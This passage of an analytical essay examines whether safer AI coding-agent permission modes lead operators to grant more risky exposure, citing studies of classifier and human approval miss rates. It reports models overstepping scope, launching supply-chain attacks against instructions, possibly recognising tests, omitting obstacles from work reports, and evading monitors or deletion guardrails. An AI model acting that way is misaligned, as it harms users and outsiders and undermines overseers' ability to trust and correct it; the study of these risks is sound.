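These decisions can be read as vendors using safety gains to get more output, much as Peltzman thought drivers used them to go faster. Anthropic and OpenAI each built a better check and presented longer unattended work as one of its benefits. Martin Emde, a software engineer at Gusto, told Anthropic that his team can work fast because it trusts auto mode to step in when it should, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). That is close to a definition of risk compensation. The timing also fits, since Anthropic first recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise have no checks, and made it the default for ordinary users only after strengthening and testing the classifier.

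The other reading is that a stronger check replaced a weak one, so safety and output improved together. In Anthropic's test, m, the share of harmful actions that no check stops, was 86.4% with human approval and 11% with auto mode. If those figures held in real work, consequential actions would have to increase almost eightfold before total harm returned to its old level. A 25% increase, matching the difference in pull requests, would still leave harm about 84% lower.

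The second reading is stronger for most users, but it depends on how careful they were before. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own work at risk, so people guarding their own projects may do better. A developer who stops 95% of harmful commands would let through more than twice as many by switching to auto mode. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents believed they read permission requests carefully, and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. Many of them are probably less careful than they think, but some may be right.

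People who always use bypass mode have the most to gain from auto mode, the new default, but if they have set bypass as their own default, Anthropic may only ask whether they want to switch. Anthropic automatically moves people who never chose a mode, including both those who read permission prompts and those who approve them without reading. Auto mode is stricter for those in this group who have written broad allow rules, because it ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

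The fairest test would compare all harm before and after the change, including harm from work people would not otherwise have given an agent. Pull requests are a poor measure of this extra exposure, because an agent that runs overnight may try far more commands for each change it finishes, and a firm that trusts auto mode may connect the agent to systems it used to keep separate. Such growth in exposure would offset part of the safety gain, and an eightfold increase would cancel it. OpenAI already combines Auto-review with sandboxing to run persistent agents, which have no obvious limit on how much work they can do.

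### Who bears the remaining harm?

Even if total harm has fallen, the people exposed to the remaining harm often gain little from the extra output. An engineering team finishes its work sooner, but its customers would not have minded waiting a day for a new feature and would suffer if an agent deleted their records. Adobe uses auto mode to build pricing pages for more than 90 countries. Its engineers review the finished pages, but a mistake they missed would reach shoppers.

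Agents can also harm the user's colleagues. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job whose name seemed the closest match, which might have belonged to someone else. In another incident, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand pods (groups of programs running together on a cluster) and prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

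These checks rely heavily on what the user has authorised. Auto-review will approve some risky actions if the user explicitly asks for them, but a customer whose records are at risk has authorised nothing. Vendors do give outsiders some protection. Anthropic's standard rules block agents from changing shared resources they didn't create, and its classifier is supposed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A better classifier therefore benefits outsiders too, even when they don't share in the extra output.

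The published figures don't show how large that benefit is. Anthropic compared harm in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode, focusing on harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. Its severity scale ran from changes the user could easily undo to irreversible damage across a whole company. Anthropic did not separately report harm to customers or other outsiders.

If developers produce more changes, maintainers, the people who look after a software project and decide which changes to accept, have more to review. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which developers complained about the burden of reviewing low-quality AI contributions. They also cite a finding that pull requests written with AI were merged faster and received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone. This may be because some of those changes were simpler, or because reviewers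 couldn't keep up. Volunteers on an open-source project may get only the extra work, while reviewers inside a firm also share in the extra output.

Clients have more power because they can refuse to buy. Questions from prospective clients prompted Bashi to prepare for an audit, and it tightened its rules while preparing. But 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had reached the live product by 16 October, and Manji expects that an auditor would read those approvals as his own. He proposes telling auditors about them and keeping a record showing that a person with authority made each decision. Otherwise, clients could feel safer because of a human check that may not have happened.

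Manji's study does not show that any client was harmed, but one episode shows how it could happen. An engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer later submitted the fix for one of them. Bashi's customers are credit funds, whose analysts still check the software's output before deciding whether to lend, so those analysts may be the last people able to catch such a mistake.

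## How much protection goes when an approval step is removed?

Removing an approval step takes away more protection if the approver was stopping a larger share of harmful actions. Studies have found that people miss between about a quarter and almost nine tenths of harmful actions.

### Approval rates

Anthropic first reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. These approval rates don't measure how many harmful requests users miss, because they also depend on how many requests are harmful. If 97% of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of real requests, more than Claude Code's users do, yet in tests by Trębacz and colleagues it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach. The rise from 93% to 97% may therefore mean that users became less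 careful, or that the agent made fewer requests worth refusing.

Users may reject far more plans (39%) than commands (3%) partly because a command tells them less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how agents ask for approval and concludes that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which is the least informative format, while plans and previews of file changes are the most informative. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports of mishandled files involved a prompt that didn't explain what the command would do. One prompt asked to run a script called setup.py, which looks routine but lets the agent run any code in the script, so a user could read the prompt carefully and still not learn of the danger.

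### One dangerous command in each session

Measuring a miss rate requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

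The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in this table come from subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

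Testers caught 5% of the commands that auto mode missed (6 of 116), compared with 13.6% of commands overall, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands. Having these testers review everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

The testers also blocked dangerous commands less often later in a session. Their rate was about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading reach their fiftieth sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

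Whatever caused the decline, it makes little difference to the harm, because even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands. Late in a session, testers caught less than a third as many as at the start, but the share they missed rose only from 83% to 95%, which raises harm by about 14%. Removing all of the average tester's approvals, with no replacement, would raise harm by about 16%.

It is hard to know how far this result applies to real work. Anthropic commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product. The testers were probably more careless than people guarding their own projects, because none of their own work was at risk and they could reasonably have assumed that a test would not let them do real damage. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, so both people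 and auto mode should have found them easier to spot than the plausible-looking mistakes that overreach often involves.

### How much extra work would cancel the gain

The break-even factor of almost eight, given earlier, comes from the tester study. Testers let through 910 commands and auto mode let through 116, so if nothing else changes, harm returns to its old level when the agent's attempts grow by a factor of

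910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8

An operator who switches from manual approval and then gives the agent three times as much work still has about 62% less harm than before. If the operator also grants access that triples the mean loss, the two changes multiply harm by nine, leaving it about 15% higher than under manual approval.

Auto mode's miss rate on real overreach gives a smaller break-even factor. It missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions that Claude attempted while working for Anthropic staff. If people would have missed these actions at the testers' rate of 86.4%, the factor is 86.4 ÷ 17, or about 5.

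That figure is rough because 17% of 52 is only about nine actions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, which would put the factor anywhere from about 9 down to 3. The testers also never saw these 52 actions. Anthropic found some of them because an employee had refused to approve them, so people stopped more of this set than you would expect from the testers' record.

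A break-even factor also only compares one level of harm with another, so it doesn't show whether the remaining harm is acceptable. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. If a firm's agents attempt a hundred such commands a year, 11 would take effect instead of about 86, but one of those 11 could still delete its customer records.

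### How auto mode decides

The classifier checks every action except low-risk ones, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. It works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second rechecks whatever the first flagged and reasons step by step about what the command would do, whether that breaks any of more than twenty rules (such as those against mass deletion or disabling logs), and whether the user authorised it.

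Anthropic added the second stage to reduce false alarms, and it gave up some protection in exchange.

| | Real overreach missed | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

With the first stage alone, the break-even factor would have been about 13. But that stage would have blocked one harmless action in twelve, and users annoyed by the frequent interruptions might have gone back to bypass mode.

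In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases it treated approval of one action as covering a similar action later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

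Auto mode's miss rate varies a great deal with what it has to judge.

| What auto mode had to judge | Share missed |
| --- | --- |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Real overreach at Anthropic | 17% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against taking 7% as the rate in real use, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

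The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test using requests in which the user's goal was clear but the target, or the damage the action could do, was not. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to this difference in tasks. The agents also often made dangerous changes by editing files in the project folder, and the classifier doesn't check those edits. The test used the spring 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed. Ji and colleagues did not test people on the same requests, so their result gives no break-even factor. If people missed 86.4% there too, switching to auto mode would add almost no protection.

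### People who stopped more

Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* gives a much better picture of human approval. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a software background, supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, from morning email to an airport trip. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had asked, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

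Participants who had to approve every action allowed only 40.3% of the overreach but 94% of the necessary actions. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that could hardly hurt anyone, while only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, participants approved 32% of the overreach.

In a second group, a model screened the actions first and sent the doubtful ones to the participant. It sent all seven cases of overreach, and participants approved 46.1% of them. If the model had refused the doubtful actions itself, as Claude Code's auto mode usually does, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven things the user needed done.

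The third group wrote standing rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never". These rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). About 60% of the overreach went ahead, compared with 40% under per-action approval, so if every case did equal damage, the rules would allow about 50% more harm.

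The rules failed mostly because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, a person had approved 133. Participants with rules felt about as much in control as those without.

The experiment can't show that this is risk compensation, with people relaxing because they had written rules to protect themselves. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so those who did see the prompts may have been the more permissive participants. Ting Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, though the gap was slightly larger among those recruited earlier.

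### Why the testers missed so much more

Ting Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, even though those commands were supposed to be obvious. Part of the reason is probably that Ting Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, while a developer usually sees the command itself.

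Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information matters in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They asked 80 volunteers to each make 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe, and randomly varied only what the prompt displayed.

 

People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a short description of the action. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and also adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps cut it to 32.5%. Presenting the same facts as a single statement of what the action would cause cut it to 24%, but with only 20 people per version, this last drop could be chance.

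The log matters because some harm builds up over several steps. In one of their examples, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this last request has no reason to refuse. Approving actions one at a time gives little protection against this kind of harm, so removing the prompts loses little.

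Differences in information can't explain the whole gap, since people who saw only the short description still stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, three times the testers' rate. Fatigue explains little of it, because testers caught only 17% even early on. Two other differences seem more important. In the experiments by Ting Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, people only had to judge requests, while the testers were trying to finish coding work that the prompts interrupted. Harmful requests were also common in those experiments, at seven in 18 and one in two, while each tester saw only one harmful request. Someone who has just refused a bad request will probably look harder at the next. No study has varied these factors separately, so how much each contributes is a guess.

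Real developers are more like the testers on both counts, though they have more to lose. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear more of these stories and face more approval prompts. These habits are self-reported, and few people would exaggerate their carelessness, so the true rates may be higher.

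Developers can still review an agent's code afterwards, but that check may weaken with experience too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the study didn't measure code quality, so approvals may have risen because the agents wrote better code.

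### Who would lose by switching to auto mode

The break-even factor depends on which approver auto mode replaces. This table uses both of auto mode's miss rates from Anthropic's tests. Auto mode was never tested on the requests in the middle three rows, so those factors are only illustrations.

| Approver | Harmful actions missed | Break-even factor if auto mode misses 11% | If it misses 17% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
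| Average tester at Anthropic's vendor | 86.4% | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Volunteer with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 55.0% | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Participant approving every action (Ting Yan) | 40.3% | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Volunteer with the fullest prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 24.2% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Very careful reviewer (invented) | 5% | 0.45 | 0.29 |

A factor below 1 means that harm rises even if the agent does no extra work.

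Anthropic's data can't show how many reviewers are consistently careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% refusal rate could mean that one person in seven reads every prompt, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. Even if all 143 testers who refused the command were consistently careful, switching to auto mode would reduce their protection only slightly, because it missed six of the commands they stopped, or about 4%. The other 910 testers would be much better protected.

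A careful reviewer has an advantage over the classifier because she knows what she meant, so she doesn't have to work out whether "clean up the PR" covers a force-push. She may also know things the classifier can't see, such as that a database labelled "test" holds real customer records. Anthropic withholds the results of commands from the classifier so that hostile text in them can't influence it. As a result, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up. Anthropic has since let it see some extra facts, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work.

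Her advantage depends on having time to use it. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds on the most detailed prompts. OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 agent actions included 720 requests, of which Auto-review passed three on to the user. At 33 seconds each, all 720 would take her more than six and a half hours, and the three would take less than two minutes.

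## Can an operator tell how an agent will behave in rare, high-stakes cases?

An operator mostly cannot tell how an agent will behave in rare, high-stakes cases. A careful operator can judge each command she reviews, but to stop reviewing she has to predict thousands of commands she will never see, including the few that could do severe harm. Her evidence comes almost entirely from ordinary work. If that evidence makes her trust the agent more than its safety warrants, the chance of disaster can rise, as in Trammell's model.

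### What the operator sees

A careful agent asks its operator which branch she meant, or declines to delete a folder that holds unsaved work, and session after session ends with passing tests and nothing broken. This is evidence about how the agent will behave in rare, high-stakes cases, but it is weaker than it seems. A clarifying question shows that the agent noticed one ambiguity, but the operator never hears about the ones it missed. The deletions she sees it decline tend to be the obviously risky ones. Most sessions without damage end that way because nothing in them could have gone badly wrong.

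An operator can't see what an agent would do with an administrator's credentials, or what it would do if it could finish a task only by doing something it shouldn't. She may also miss mistakes the agent has already made, such as changing a setting in a way that breaks something a month later.

Operators can't rely on asking the agent how it will behave in these cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, which it defines as going out of scope or breaking a rule to reach a goal by a shortcut. The models did not reliably admit this when asked.

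A model may also take a dangerous action that it says would be harmful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people outside an AISI test. They simulated the moment before the harmful step and added evidence to the model's notes that the target was a real person. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models they compared often went ahead in situations where, when asked, they said that going ahead would harm real people. In an extreme version, a section of the notes told the model not to attack, and Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

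The size of this gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in three models. The models had also inherited Mythos 5's half-finished plan, so the experiment can't show how often they would have reached that point on their own. But an operator who interviews an agent about a dangerous case shouldn't assume that its answers predict its behaviour.

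### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent fails seriously in a share p of its runs. The chance that n runs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find out what a clean record rules out, look for the failure rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

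Anthropic found that users with about 750 sessions of experience fully auto-approve more than 40% of sessions. If a developer has completed 750 sessions without a failure, her record rules out failure rates above one in 250 sessions. The table shows how long it would take to rule out lower rates.

| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out | Time needed at 5 runs a day | Time needed at 10,000 runs a day |
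| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 750 | Above 1 in 250 | 5 months | 2 hours |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 20 months | 7 hours |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 16 years | 3 days |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,600 years | 10 months |

The firm in the last column learns faster because it is exposed to more failures. If the true rate of serious failure is one in 10,000, the firm should expect one a day and the developer one every five and a half years, so the same agent could look flawless to her and alarming to the firm.

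Her record is also weak evidence of whether she has a good agent or a bad one. An agent that fails once in 10,000 sessions has a 93% chance of completing 750 sessions without a failure, and one that fails ten times as often has a 47% chance. If she initially thought the two were equally likely, 750 clean sessions should make her about two-thirds sure that she has the better one. Most people would probably feel much surer than that.

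The agent may not be dangerous, because the bound is only the highest rate that fits the record and the true rate could be far lower. The operator may have good reasons to expect a lower rate, such as the vendor's tests, but her own experience adds little to them.

The bound also assumes that future runs will be like past ones, and an operator who responds to a clean record by widening permissions breaks that assumption. If all 750 sessions ran on a copy of the code on her laptop, the agent could not have destroyed the production database in any of them, so n is zero for that failure.

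Risky moments may be rare even when permissions stay the same. If one session in a hundred gives the agent a real opportunity to overreach, 750 sessions would contain about seven or eight such opportunities. After eight opportunities without a failure, the agent could still be failing in up to about 30% of them. If the operator notices only half of the failures, that upper bound doubles to about 60%.

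When an operator moves to a new model version, she has to start a new record of how the agent behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. A developer who moved to each model on those dates and ran five sessions a day would have had about 375 sessions with the first one. If none failed, that would be enough to rule out failure rates above 0.8%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 in the same period, she would have needed 400 sessions a day. The old record is still useful if the new version behaves like the old one, but she can't tell from that record whether it does.

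### Trust that comes from routine work

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms before AI agents existed. In *Trust in Automation*, John Lee and Katrina See (2004) call a person's trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on automation where it fails, and too little leads them to ignore useful help. Lee and See argue that trust should be specific to a function and a situation. A developer may have good reason to trust an agent to tidy up code but none to trust it to choose cloud permissions. Bypass mode removes the prompts for both tasks, which makes this distinction hard to act on.

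They recommend showing people how the automation has performed in the past. That works well for errors that happen every week. For an error that happens once in 10,000 runs, the record is a long list of successes, which may raise an operator's trust when it should stay the same.

Reliable automation also makes people worse at noticing when it fails. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. A developer who supervises three agents while answering email is in this situation, so even the failures that occur while she is nominally watching may never enter her record.

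Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that automation leaves people with the tasks designers couldn't automate and takes away the practice they need to do them well. The most successful systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may require the most investment in operator training. Bainbridge also notes that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens.

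The best summary of the experiments is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 of them. As automation took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. A coding agent that proposes commands for approval already selects actions, and turning off the approval prompts takes the automation further, though the systems in the experiments were much simpler than agents.

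Workers might lose the skill to oversee agents as well as the habit. For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong when agents do particular jobs. "Capability erosion", which includes the loss of oversight skills, accounted for 21.3% of the risk scenarios in their final collection, mostly where the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. Forty-five workers who rated a sample found the scenarios plausible. The risk is therefore worth watching for, but model-written scenarios can't show how often it happens.

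### Cars that share the driving

Driver assistance shows how trust grows over weeks in which nothing goes wrong. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, funded by American insurers, has studied adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, and lane centring helps with steering. Drivers are supposed to supervise both.

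In 2020 Ian Reagan and colleagues at the institute reported on 20 Massachusetts drivers who each spent a month with a car that had one or both of these features. Those with both were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking their hands off the wheel, at the end of the month as at the start. Once they were used to lane centring, they were 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Each group had only ten people, so the exact multiples are uncertain. The car had not become any safer, but the drivers had had a month of uneventful trips, which is roughly what a developer has after her first few hundred sessions.

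In 2021 Samuel Monfort and colleagues at the institute reported that 40 drivers around Boston were 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit on highways when they had the assistance switched on. The institute estimated that the extra speed would raise the risk of a fatal crash by about 10%. That figure covers only the added risk from speeding, not the net effect of the system, which also has benefits such as keeping a longer gap. The drivers also chose when to turn the system on, and may have done so when they already wanted to go fast.

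### Are newer agents more careful?

Risk compensation requires an improvement for people to respond to, and OpenAI reports one. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, describes Astra as better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

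*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security company Socket, reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. That is about one in 1,600 tasks for Astra and one in 740 for Sol, a difference too large to be luck. But a developer with 750 sessions would probably not have noticed it, because at those rates she would have had a 62% chance of seeing no flags with Astra and a 36% chance with Sol. The break-even factor is also small, since giving Astra a little more than twice Sol's exposure would cancel the improvement.

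AISI, which tested the same models, found the opposite. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave each model difficult hacking exercises with a list of systems it was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated everything outside the agent, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers counted how often an agent left the exercise and tried to slip harmful code into other people's software. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

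Both findings can be right. OpenAI's simulation reproduced everyday coding work, while AISI's exercises put the agent under pressure and left a forbidden route open to it. An agent could easily have become more careful in everyday work and less careful under pressure. That is the worst combination for an operator, because nearly all the behavior she sees is in everyday work.

AISI obtained its figures with OpenAI's safeguards against this kind of activity switched off. Those safeguards would probably have stopped much of it. Astra may also have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. In a later version of the test by Järviniemi and colleagues, it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the behaviour, but point out that Astra sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real,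 and that the attacks broke its instructions either way.

Some of the increase may also come from skill. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, whereas Astra's and Sol's mostly mentioned scope or harm. GPT-5.5's perfect score may therefore reflect the limits of its ability more than its judgment. An operator who gave such an agent better tools and credentials would remove the obstacles that had stopped it from attacking.

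The clarifying questions in AISI's test could also have misled an observer into thinking Astra was the most conscientious model. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early testing, it asked for permission in 82% of runs, while the older models never asked. But nobody was there to answer, and the software sent back a standard message telling it to continue and use its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Its questions might have prevented the attacks if a person had been present, so they are much less useful on long unsupervised runs. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the researchers clarified the instructions by adding a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope.

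Anthropic's newer models look far more careful than its older ones. These are the shares of runs in which each model attempted the final step of an attack in the test by Järviniemi and colleagues, which covered both companies' models:

| Company | Model | Share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
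| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The swings show that an operator's record with one model may be of little use in predicting how the next will behave. They may also overstate the improvement, because the newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the later models behave better or are just better at recognising a test. In the rebuilt incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often went ahead with the attack, despite scoring 1% or less here.

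OpenAI's evidence has the same weakness, and OpenAI says in its system card that evaluation awareness limits what the results show. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection to what it calls OpenAI's headline alignment test, which hid a second, forbidden answer in the setup around difficult hacking problems. The post also argues more broadly that a model only pretending to be aligned could still pass many of OpenAI's published tests, though this doesn't show that Astra is pretending.

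The evidence from OpenAI's later models is inconclusive. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Newer versions can therefore be worse, though in this case the developer noticed before release. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects such tests to become more misleading over time and so considers similar scores a step backward.

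GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than its predecessor to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. An operator who no longer approves each action relies heavily on those reports, and such omissions will make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

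## Has severe harm risen or fallen as permissions widened?

Nobody can yet say whether severe harm from AI agents has risen or fallen as operators gave the agents wider permissions, because no company or public body seems to publish regular counts of such harm.

A count of severe accidents over time would show whether harm rose, but explaining the change would also require figures on exposure. If severe accidents doubled while exposure grew tenfold, agents would be causing one-fifth as many per unit of exposure, but operators would have more than cancelled that gain by increasing exposure. If accidents doubled and exposure stayed the same, the agents would be doing worse. Vendors could compile both figures for their own products. Until one does, the best public evidence is a set of partial counts and a few well-documented accidents.

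### Counts of reported incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, searches the social network X for evidence of AI systems evading their users' control. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026).

For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected posts containing screenshots of or links to conversations with AI systems, and scored each one for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what the user wants) or related behaviour. They identified 698 separate incidents in more than 183,000 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9 times over the period, while the number of posts discussing scheming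 grew only 1.7 times, so increased discussion probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

Greater use might explain the rise in incidents. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with coding agents at work has more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code was also gaining users quickly. If agents did about five times as much work in March as in October, the number of incidents per unit of work didn't change, but nobody has measured how much work they did.

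These incidents also vary greatly in severity. In one, a personal agent called OpenClaw removed a member of an Australian gym from the waiting list for a morning class so that its own user could have the place. The agent couldn't put the other person back, so it had done irreversible harm to an outsider, but this was far less severe than losing a customer database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, though some agents got around guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones.

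The observatory expects its figures to be too low, because it counts only incidents that somebody notices, recognises as important and posts about. Most of the posts come from software developers, and a firm whose agent has damaged a customer's data has good reasons to keep quiet. July's figure may partly reflect publicity, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the software repository Hugging Face that month, and people who had read about it may have been quicker to post about their own agents.

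The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI of every kind, is also growing. It added 148 incidents between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), compared with 101 listed for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). But these include deepfakes and advertising scams, and the editors add some incidents long after they happen. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to classify the same incidents, including by severity of harm. That could reveal a trend in severe harm among reported incidents, but not among unreported ones.

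OpenAI has published figures from five months of monitoring tens of millions of its internal coding runs, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. About 1,000 runs, or fewer than one in 10,000, set off alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. None reached the highest level, but that level is meant for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, so an agent that wiped a database through carelessness might not reach it. The figures also cover a single period, so they show no trend. If OpenAI repeated the count every few months and recorded the damage as well as the behaviour, the results would show whether severe harm was rising or falling at that one company.

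### Serious harm in flagged sessions

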